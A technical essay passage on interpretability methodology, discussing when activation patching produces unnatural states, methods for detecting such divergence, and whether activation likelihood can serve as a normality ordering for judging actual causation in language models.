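Some unnatural states don't affect the question an experimenter is studying. Suppose two numbers in a layer rise and fall together, and later layers use only the sign of the second. A "low" prompt gives (1, 1) and a "high" prompt gives (5, 5). Patching the low prompt's second number into the high prompt gives (5, 1), which never occurs naturally. But the second number is still positive, so the output can't change. Grant and colleagues call such a divergence harmless. Whether it is harmless depends on the claim being tested, because the same patch could mislead someone studying the individual weights that read the second number.

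A divergence is pernicious if it changes behaviour through a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind. Grant and colleagues construct a small circuit with four inputs and three ReLU units:

- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The circuit answers "class A" if its units sum to more than zero. Each class has two natural states. The average A state minus the average B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and mean-difference patching adds this difference to the B states to turn them into A.

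| State | Inputs | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A₂ | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B₁ | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₂ | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₁, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B₂, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patched states produce the answer "A", but this doesn't show that the experiment has found what distinguishes the classes. The patched B₁ gets its whole score from unit 3, which is inactive in all four natural states. A witness built this way would make unit 3 pivotal, although the circuit doesn't use it to recognize class A.

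Grant and colleagues point out that the answer "A" disappears if we first move the patched state to the nearest mixture of natural A states, but this is weaker evidence that divergence caused the effect than they take it to be. The nearest mixture, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is halfway between A₁ and A₂, and the circuit gives it a score of zero, so it is not a typical A state either. The patched B₂ moves to the same point and also loses its "A", even though its score came from unit 1, which A₁ also uses.

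They also propose a procedure for classifying a divergence as harmless or harmful. The procedure finds the natural states nearest to the altered one, fits a flat surface to them, and measures the altered state's offset from that surface. It then adds the offset to many natural states and classifies the divergence as harmless if the output never changes by more than a set tolerance. For the patched B₁, the offset is −0.5 in the fourth input. Adding it to A₁ switches on unit 3 and raises the total from 0.25 to 0.5, so the procedure correctly classifies the divergence as harmful.

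The procedure can still miss what Grant and colleagues call dormant changes, which affect behaviour only in certain contexts. In their example, they add a context variable to the circuit that favours a third answer, C. The answer switches to C once this variable passes 0.75 in the patched circuit, where B₁ has been altered, but only once it passes 1.25 in the unpatched circuit. An experimenter who tested only contexts below 0.75 would not notice the difference. A claim about one prompt leaves fewer contexts to consider, but each contingency that alters other components creates a new context.

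### Training alterations to stay close

Where an experimenter trains the intervention, as in DAS, the training can penalize divergence. Suppose a swap should leave an activation encoding the value u for one variable and w for another. Grant and colleagues average natural activations that already encode u and w, and use this average, h*, as a target for the altered activation ĥ. Their counterfactual latent loss is

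½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h*),

which is lower when the two vectors are close together and point the same way. The experimenter adds a multiple of this loss to the usual DAS objective, which rewards swaps that produce the predicted behaviour.

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, small multiples of the new loss reduced the divergence without lowering the accuracy of the swaps. On artificial data with ten classes, training on the new loss alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. Directions learned this way also worked better on classes left out of training. Over 30 training runs, differences in divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on those classes.

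The loss reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and Grant and colleagues warn that a small divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. The loss's target can also be unnatural, since the average of A₁ and A₂ is the state that the circuit does not classify as A. The loss is also of little use for a contingency such as "A at zero and everything else at its actual value", because there is nothing to train.

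### Distance and norm checks

The easiest check on an intervention that an experimenter has already chosen is to measure how far it moves an activation. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) did this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, which studies how Gemma 3 27B arrives at statements such as "almost certain". They altered the residual stream at the line break after the model's answer, where the model seems to store its confidence. They compared each altered activation with the original by the cosine similarity of their directions and the ratio of their lengths. As a benchmark, they made the same comparisons between natural activations from 3,000 trials.

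Patching, replacement by a mean and the weaker steering all passed, with similarities of about 0.999. The middle 90% of natural pairs ranged from about 0.998 to 1. The stronger steering failed because its similarities, between 0.992 and 0.995, were below that range, although the paper describes them as "well within" it. It turned some activations by about 7 degrees, while natural pairs rarely differ by more than about 4. The length ratios, from 0.91 to 1.10, stayed within the natural range.

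A control position, the token after the line break, provides better evidence than the distances. The same interventions there moved activations by similar amounts but had almost no effect on the stated confidence. Patching at the line break restored 24.3% of the confidence that an earlier corruption had removed, compared with −1.4% at the control. General disruption is therefore unlikely to explain the effect at the line break, though a hidden pathway that starts only there could still explain it.

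The two measures can show that an alteration is no larger than the difference between two ordinary trials, but not that its direction is natural. They treat every direction alike, and even a very small step can take a state at the edge of a disc outside it. The high similarities between unrelated questions also suggest that most of each activation is shared across questions, so subtracting the average activation first would probably make the check more sensitive.

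A better check takes account of the directions in which activations normally vary. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for interpreting reward models, which score other models' answers, records the mean μ and covariance Σ of each component's natural activations. It then computes the Mahalanobis distance of an altered activation a,

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)),

which measures distance relative to the usual spread in each direction. The check can therefore flag an unusual combination of numbers within one head's output. It would still pass the joint silence of A and B, because it tests each component separately.

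By default, the library flags activations with D above 2. For a single normally distributed number, this cut-off flags about 5% of natural values. But D grows with the number of dimensions. For a vector of 64 numbers it is typically about 8, so the same cut-off would flag nearly every natural activation.

The library labels a flagged patch harmless if its effect is less than a tenth of the original score difference, and pernicious otherwise. This rule is of little use for actual causation because a witness has to change the outcome, so its effect will usually be large. The rule would therefore label almost every flagged witness pernicious, whichever pathway produced the effect.

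### Curves fitted to natural activations

When activations for a task follow a recognizable shape, an experimenter can fit that shape and keep altered activations on it. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations for each correct answer and drew a smooth curve through the seven averages, which formed a loop with the days in order. Such a curve, or its counterpart in more dimensions, is called a manifold.

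Wurgaft and colleagues then moved the activation from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, the model's probabilities shifted steadily through the days in between. The straight line cut across the loop, and the probabilities jumped between days that aren't adjacent. To measure how unnatural the outputs were, they fitted a second curve to the model's ordinary output probabilities and added up the outputs' distance from it along each path.

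| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The straight-line results suggest that any replacement value lying between natural ones may be one the network would not produce. Mean ablation, for example, would use the average over all seven days, which falls near the middle of the loop, where there is no reason to expect an activation.

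A point on the curve resembles what the layer typically contains when the answer is a particular day, or something between two neighbouring days, so it is a sensible alternative value for a candidate cause. But the curve runs through averages, so it doesn't show how far a natural activation may stray from it. It also covers only one task and one layer, and a researcher must know beforehand which concept to sort the activations by. Wurgaft and colleagues describe a more general version in which paths count as longer when they pass through regions where activations are rare. To use it without fitting a separate curve for every task, a researcher would need an estimate of how common activations are in each part of the space.

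### A generative model of activations

In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to learn the distribution of another network's activations without assuming that the distribution has a particular shape. They trained it on one billion residual-stream activations from a middle layer of a Llama model as it processed web pages from the FineWeb collection. They trained separate models for a 1-billion-parameter Llama and an 8-billion-parameter one.

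Theirs is a diffusion model, the kind of system often used to generate images. Training mixes a real activation z₀ with random noise ε in varying proportions,

z = (1 − t)z₀ + tε,

and the model learns to predict the direction from the activation to the noise, ε − z₀. To generate a new activation, it starts from pure noise at t = 1 and takes small steps in the opposite direction until t reaches 0.

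The same process can pull an altered activation back towards natural ones. Luo and colleagues mix the activation with an equal share of noise (t = 0.5), then use the denoising model to remove the noise over 20 steps. Adding more noise allows larger corrections but preserves less of the intended change. Doing this after steering made the steered network's text more fluent for the same strength of effect.

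The generated activations were checked with the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two samples. The lower bound below is the distance between two samples of real activations.

| | Lower bound | Generated activations | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.99 |
| Llama 8B | 2.60 | 5.93 | 6.91 |

The best generated samples are more than twice as far from real activations as real activations are from one another. Matching means and covariances would not rule out hidden pathways either, because two sets of activations can have the same means and covariances but contain different combinations of values.

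The projection repairs a contingency more than it tests one, because it replaces the state the experimenter chose with a more natural one. A changed answer therefore no longer shows what the chosen state would have done. The projection also distorts unaltered activations. When Luo and colleagues passed activations from the 8-billion-parameter Llama through it, the model's prediction loss rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for a sparse autoencoder. The added noise might erase a contribution as small as E's. Luo and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model's loss could flag unusual activations, which would test the chosen state itself, but they leave this to future work.

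Their model also treats each token's activation separately, without information about the prompt. It can make an activation resemble one the layer produces somewhere in web text, but it can't be used to check whether the activation fits the other tokens in this prompt. If we patched in one token's complete activation from a different prompt, it would count as natural under the model even if the surrounding text made that activation impossible.

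A check on the residual stream also can't show whether the network would produce the individual heads' values, because the stream contains only their sum. If an experimenter lowers A from 4 to 0 and raises B from 3 to 7, the total is still 10.1. If the two heads write in the same direction, the stream doesn't change, even if B has never contributed 7.

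## Whether the distribution of activations can supply the normality ordering

Nobody could write a normality ordering for a million components by hand, but every run of a network produces data about its behaviour. The tests described so far use this data to check whether an altered activation looks natural. The same data might supply the whole ordering, with more likely contingencies counting as more normal.

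### A cut-off and a ranking

The proposal starts with a record of the network's activations on a chosen set of reference prompts, taken at some location, which could be one component, a layer or the whole network. Let p(s) be the likelihood, according to this record, of the activations that a state s has at that location. This is a probability if the states are discrete, such as which heads are silent, and a probability density if the activations vary continuously.

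The proposal has two forms. Under the cut-off, a witness s′ counts for AC2 only if

p(s′) > ε,

where the researcher fixes a small number ε in advance. Halpern and Hitchcock's threshold becomes a relative cut-off, p(s′) ≥ p(s), where s is the actual state. Under the ranking, every witness counts, and each cause gets the likelihood of its likeliest witness as its score.

Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Counterfactuals With Necessary Backtracking*, developed a cut-off of this kind for a different purpose, to predict what would have happened in situations close to the available data. In their example, a bus brakes suddenly, and Tom falls and injures Jerry. The data are unlikely to include anyone who stood still through such braking, so the counterfactual in which Tom doesn't fall also has the bus slowing gradually.

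Their rule scores the variable they want to change, and every variable upstream of it, by how natural its value is given the values of its direct causes. Every score must exceed ε. If changing only that variable fails this test, the rule also changes upstream variables, making the smallest total change that passes.

### The case for using likelihood

The distribution of activations comes from the network itself, so researchers don't have to invent norms for attention heads. *Graded Causation and Defaults* includes statistical frequency as one meaning of "normal". Ranking activations by likelihood also makes it harder to choose an ordering to get a desired verdict, because anyone with the same network, prompts and method of measurement will get the same figures.

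Likelihood also limits which alternative values the candidate can take, a choice AC2 leaves open. For example, a cut-off based on head E's recorded values rules out −3.95, the value that made E a but-for cause. Experimenters do use extreme values. Grant and colleagues mention patching experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15.

Halpern and Pass use an example to show why such a limit is needed. Bob is in a room with a ticking bomb, which he can defuse by entering a secret 100-digit code. He runs away and the bomb explodes. Under the modified definition, his running away caused the explosion, because he could have entered the right code instead. If Bob had to guess, his chance of success was 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and a cut-off would exclude that alternative. With a one-digit code his chance would be 1 in 10, and running away could count as a cause, which Halpern and Pass also find reasonable.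 Like the right 100-digit code, some possible value of a large activation vector may change the output, even if the network would never produce that value.

Experiments would be needed to show how much this shortens a list of causes. Grant and colleagues measured how far interventions move activations, but did not compare how many components count as causes with and without a limit. Strobel and colleagues made a related comparison for input features and found that respecting the dependencies between features roughly halved the median number of minimal causes.

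In a large network, the cut-off would be hard to set. Take the earlier example of a candidate that contributes 0.001 alongside 50 larger companions, and suppose each of the 51 components is silent on a tenth of prompts, independently. The smallest minimal sets have at least 15 members. The probability that 15 particular components are silent and the rest active is

0.1¹⁵ × 0.9³⁶ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁷.

A witness with 17 silent components, the smallest number likely to include the candidate, has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹. A cut-off between these two figures could exclude the candidate and keep some larger contributors, but a cut-off above both would leave the output with no causes. Researchers couldn't estimate such probabilities by counting, because even a billion recorded runs would almost certainly include neither state.

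### Changing a component or changing the prompt

A network with fixed weights is deterministic, so the prompt determines every activation. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts also produce different states, so the probability of a complete state is the probability of its prompt. Ranking complete states by likelihood therefore means ranking texts by how often people write them, which has little to do with how the heads work. A state in which E is inactive and every other component is unchanged has probability zero unless some prompt produces it.

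The rule proposed by Hao and colleagues has the same result. It assumes that a variable can vary somewhat even when its direct causes are fixed, as Tom might or might not keep his balance. A head has only one possible value given its inputs, so every altered value fails the test, and applying the rule requires tracing each change back to the prompt.

Philosophers have long debated a similar choice. In a deterministic world, an event could have happened differently only if the laws had been broken or the earlier conditions had been different. David Lewis imagined a "small miracle" that breaks the laws to change the event but leaves its past alone. Interventions in causal models work the same way. Backtracking counterfactuals instead keep the laws and change the past.

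von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, use a small model to show that the two options can give different answers. Let X = U₁, Y = X + U₂ and Z = X + Y + U₃, where the background values U₁, U₂ and U₃ are 1, 1 and −1. Then X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2. What would Z have been if Y had been 3? An intervention leaves X at 1, so Z = 3. If we backtrack by raising U₁ to 2, X also becomes 2 and Z = 4. If U₁ and U₂ share the change equally, Z = 3.5. To choose among such answers, the backtracking account needs a measure of how close each alternative background is to the actual one.

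In a language model, the prompt is the only background, so asking what would have happened if E had been silent means asking what the model would have output on the nearest prompt where E is silent. Many other heads would probably behave differently on that prompt too, and any of them could be responsible for a different answer.

Backtracking can add causes instead of removing them. Halpern and Pass show this with an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it before Billy's arrives. Billy's throw is not a cause under the modified definition. But suppose that in the closest state where Billy doesn't throw, Suzy doesn't throw either. The bottle then survives, and Billy's throw becomes a cause. By the same reasoning, a head that had no effect on the output would count as a cause if it were active on the same prompts as a head that contributed to the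 output. Halpern and Pass can prevent this by also requiring the background to keep its actual value, but that brings back the interventions that a strict likelihood rule forbids.

von Kügelgen and colleagues also prove that backtracking counterfactuals alone can't reveal causal structure. Suppose X copies Y, or Y copies X, or both copy the same background variable. All three models answer every backtracking question identically. An interpretability researcher needs to tell these cases apart, because a head that drives the answer differs from one that merely accompanies it. Some suppositions also have no backtracking solution. If Y always copies X, no background makes them differ, so an experimenter could never freeze one while changing the other.

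Von Kügelgen and colleagues don't propose backtracking as a replacement for interventions. They cite experiments in which people tended to backtrack when explicitly asked what would have caused an imagined event, but mostly did not when asked about its effects. They also quote the philosopher James Woodward, who thinks that backtracking is useful for diagnosis and that interventions are appropriate for asking whether one thing caused another.

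A strict likelihood rule can still answer questions about which inputs lead to which behaviour. Mishra and colleagues point out that, in safety testing, making a model behave harmfully by steering its activations shows what someone with access to its internals can do, but not that any prompt would have the same effect.

For actual causation, the best reply is to check for approximate resemblance one layer at a time, as practical tests already do. If the experimenter copies a whole layer from another prompt, at every text position, the later layers compute exactly what they would have on that prompt. To isolate one component, the experimenter has to create a state that no prompt produces, and ε determines how unusual that state may be. A rule strict enough to guarantee that the network would behave that way turns the intervention into a change of prompt, so loosening the rule to avoid this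 gives up the guarantee.

### Likelihood depends on the choice of coordinates

Checking a layer means estimating a density, and densities depend on how we measure the activations. Suppose a component's activation x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x. The density is 1.6 at x = 0.8 and 0.8 at x = 0.4, so 0.8 ranks as more normal. Now describe the same activation by y = x⁴. Converting a density to new coordinates means dividing by the rate at which y changes with x:

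2x / 4x³ = 1 / (2x²).

The density is now about 0.78 for the first activation and 3.1 for the second, so the order reverses. Raising x to the fourth power moves small values closer together and large ones farther apart, but the network and its activations haven't changed.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that this problem is general. For any distribution with a positive density on a convex region, a reversible change of coordinates can make every point equally dense, or give the points almost any ranking. In two or more dimensions, such a change can swap the densities of two chosen points while keeping the overall distribution the same. Better density estimates would not help, because the proofs assume that we already know the true density.

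A change of units can alter a comparison between heads. If we multiply the vectors a head collects by 10 and divide the matrix that passes them to the residual stream by 10, the network computes the same outputs. But if the head's vector has 64 numbers, its density falls by a factor of 10⁶⁴. A ranking that scored each head's witness by that head's own density would then probably put this head's witness last.

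One of Hao and colleagues' measures corrects for units by multiplying the density by e raised to the power of the distribution's entropy, which reflects how spread out the distribution is. This cancels the effect of a uniform change of scale, but not of an uneven one such as x⁴. Another of their measures uses percentiles and treats values near either end as unnatural. For a single number, percentiles stay the same under any change of coordinates that preserves the order. But if a neuron's activation is close to 2 half the time and close to −2 the other half, then 0 is at the 50th percentile, and the measure rates it as perfectly normal even though it never occurs.

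Using the network's own activations as coordinates is a reasonable convention, because later layers read them directly, but it still leaves choices, such as whether to measure a neuron before or after its activation function. A large shift along a direction that later layers don't read can also make a state unlikely under the density without affecting the output. Grant and colleagues treat such shifts as harmless for claims about the output, so there is little reason to reject a witness for containing one.

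Le Lan and Dinh suggest two alternatives to density that stay the same when the coordinates change. One is the probability of a whole region, such as "head A is silent", though someone still has to decide how little activity counts as silence. The other is the density divided by the density of a second, background distribution. This ratio stays the same because a change of coordinates scales both densities by the same factor.

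The ratio requires an explicit guess about what abnormal states look like. An experimenter can make a good guess by using the states that the ablations produce as the background, but adding a new kind of ablation to that background could change the rank of an existing one.

### The likeliest state may never occur

*Graded Causation and Defaults* describes the statistical sense of "normal" as being at or near the mode or the mean. With many dimensions, the mean can be a state that practically never happens, even when it is also the mode. Suppose a layer has 4,096 activations, each an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared distance from the mean averages 4,096, so a typical state is about

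√4,096 = 64

units from the mean. Fewer than one state in a hundred million is within 60 units. Yet the density is highest at the mean, where it exceeds that of a typical state by a factor of about e²⁰⁴⁸, or 10⁸⁸⁹. The mean is denser than any other single point, but a shell of radius 64 contains vastly more points than the region around the centre.

The layer that Luo and colleagues modelled in their larger Llama also has 4,096 activations per token. Real activations are neither independent nor normally distributed, so these figures don't carry over directly, but the example shows a possible problem with mean ablation. In the example, replacing any component by its mean brings the state closer to the centre and raises its density, so the relative threshold would accept every mean-ablated witness. If these ablations removed the same contributions as in the example of 50 companions, all of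 the roughly 200 billion minimal sets containing the tiny contributor would pass the threshold, whereas a cut-off of one in a trillion excluded all of them when we counted how often components were silent.

A common remedy is to test for typicality instead of high density. A typical state is one whose log-density is close to the distribution's average log-density. In this example, typical states lie at a distance of about 64 from the centre, which excludes the mean. Suppose the 4,096 activations come from 64 heads with 64 activations each, and the test allows log-densities within two standard deviations of the average, about 90 either way. Replacing one head by its mean usually raises the log-density by about 32. Starting from an average state, the test would typically accept two such replacements and reject three, so it would work much like a fixed cap on the size of the contingency.

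Typicality also allows extreme values in individual components. If an experimenter starts from an average state and moves one activation from 0 to 13, the log-density falls by 84.5, which is within the permitted range. A standard normal variable goes that far from its mean only about once in 10³⁸ draws. Researchers would have to combine the test with limits on each component. Le Lan and Dinh also show that typicality, like density, depends on the coordinates.

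### Which prompts to use as reference data

Any measure of likelihood depends on the choice of reference prompts, and sometimes this dependence is appropriate. When someone strikes a match and starts a fire, people call the match a cause and the oxygen a background condition. But Halpern and Hitchcock note that people would accept the oxygen as a cause if the fire started in a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen. Similarly, a head that is active on all computer code but almost no news articles might be a background condition relative to code and a cause relative to general text.

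The example of Bob and the bomb shows that the reference class can't just be as broad as possible. If Bob knows the code, entering it is a likely alternative, even though most people in his position wouldn't know it. For a language model, the reference class might be all web text, prompts for the same task, or prompts that differ from the actual one by a word. Narrower classes suit the prompt better but provide fewer examples, and a class containing only the actual prompt provides only the actual state.

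Luo and colleagues' distribution shows how specific the data can be. It leaves out the marker at the start of each web page, so it is little help in judging whether the marker's activation is normal, even though that activation occurs on every page. They fitted the distribution to the base version of Llama, and it transferred fairly well but not perfectly to the version trained to follow instructions, where the prediction loss it added rose from 0.05 to 0.09.

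The relative threshold also admits too many witnesses when the actual state is rare, as it may be when the output is strange. Suppose one neuron in the layer of 4,096 normal activations is at 30. A witness that returns it to 0 and moves any other neuron from 0 to 30 is exactly as likely as the actual state, so the threshold admits it.

A fixed cut-off has the opposite problem. If it is strict enough to reject states with a neuron at 30, it rejects every witness that leaves that neuron at 30. Under the modified definition, every cause must then include the neuron, even if it has no effect on the answer. Minimality no longer removes it, because dropping it from the cause would make the witness fail the cut-off.

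The best reply is to judge only the altered components, by how likely their values are given the values of the unchanged ones. If the components are independent, the odd neuron then affects both sides of the comparison equally. But if they are closely related, the actual values of the altered components may be the only likely ones given the rest, and the rule then rejects nearly every intervention, as it did for complete states.

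### Common behaviour and proper functioning

Frequency also differs from the other kinds of norm that Halpern and Hitchcock allow. In the story about the pens, faculty members usually took pens despite the rule, just as the assistants did. A ranking by frequency would treat the two actions alike, but participants judged by the department's policy and blamed Professor Smith much more than the assistant.

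Machines can also do the wrong thing regularly. A smoke alarm is silent nearly all the time, but its silence during a fire is a malfunction. If a language model makes the same arithmetic mistake on every problem of a certain kind, the activations that produce the mistake are statistically normal for those problems. A correct calculation might involve a state the model has never been in, and ranking by likelihood would put a witness with that state last.

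The training objective might supply a better norm. During pretraining, a model learns to assign high probability to whatever comes next in its training text. This sets a standard for outputs that is close to a statistical norm, because it rewards matching the text's frequencies, including those of common errors. A researcher could apply this standard to a single head by calling the head's activation proper if replacing it would worsen the model's predictions. However, a head with a perfect backup would never qualify. The result could also vary with the settings of the other heads, as it did in Nam and colleagues' experiments with gates.

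Halpern and Hitchcock point out a related problem. Applying a norm such as "don't cause problems" requires first deciding what caused the problem. A norm based on prediction loss partly avoids this, since an experimenter can measure how replacing an activation changes the loss without deciding whether the activation was an actual cause. But the measured change again depends on the replacement value and on which other heads are active.

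Designers' purposes, where they exist, give clearer standards of normality. A company may want its model to refuse certain requests, and engineers add a router to a mixture-of-experts model to distribute tokens among its experts. But designers assign purposes only to the model's behaviour and a few of its parts, not to most attention heads.

How much this matters depends on why someone is looking for causes. Hitchcock and Knobe argue that judgments of actual causation help people find good targets for correction. An engineer repairing the arithmetic mistake needs to know which components would have to change for the model to answer correctly, even if the resulting state is unusual. Lombrozo suggests instead that these judgments identify dependencies that carry over to other situations. Someone predicting the model's behaviour on similar prompts has little use for a dependency that appears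 only in states the model never enters, so discounting unlikely states is sensible for that purpose.
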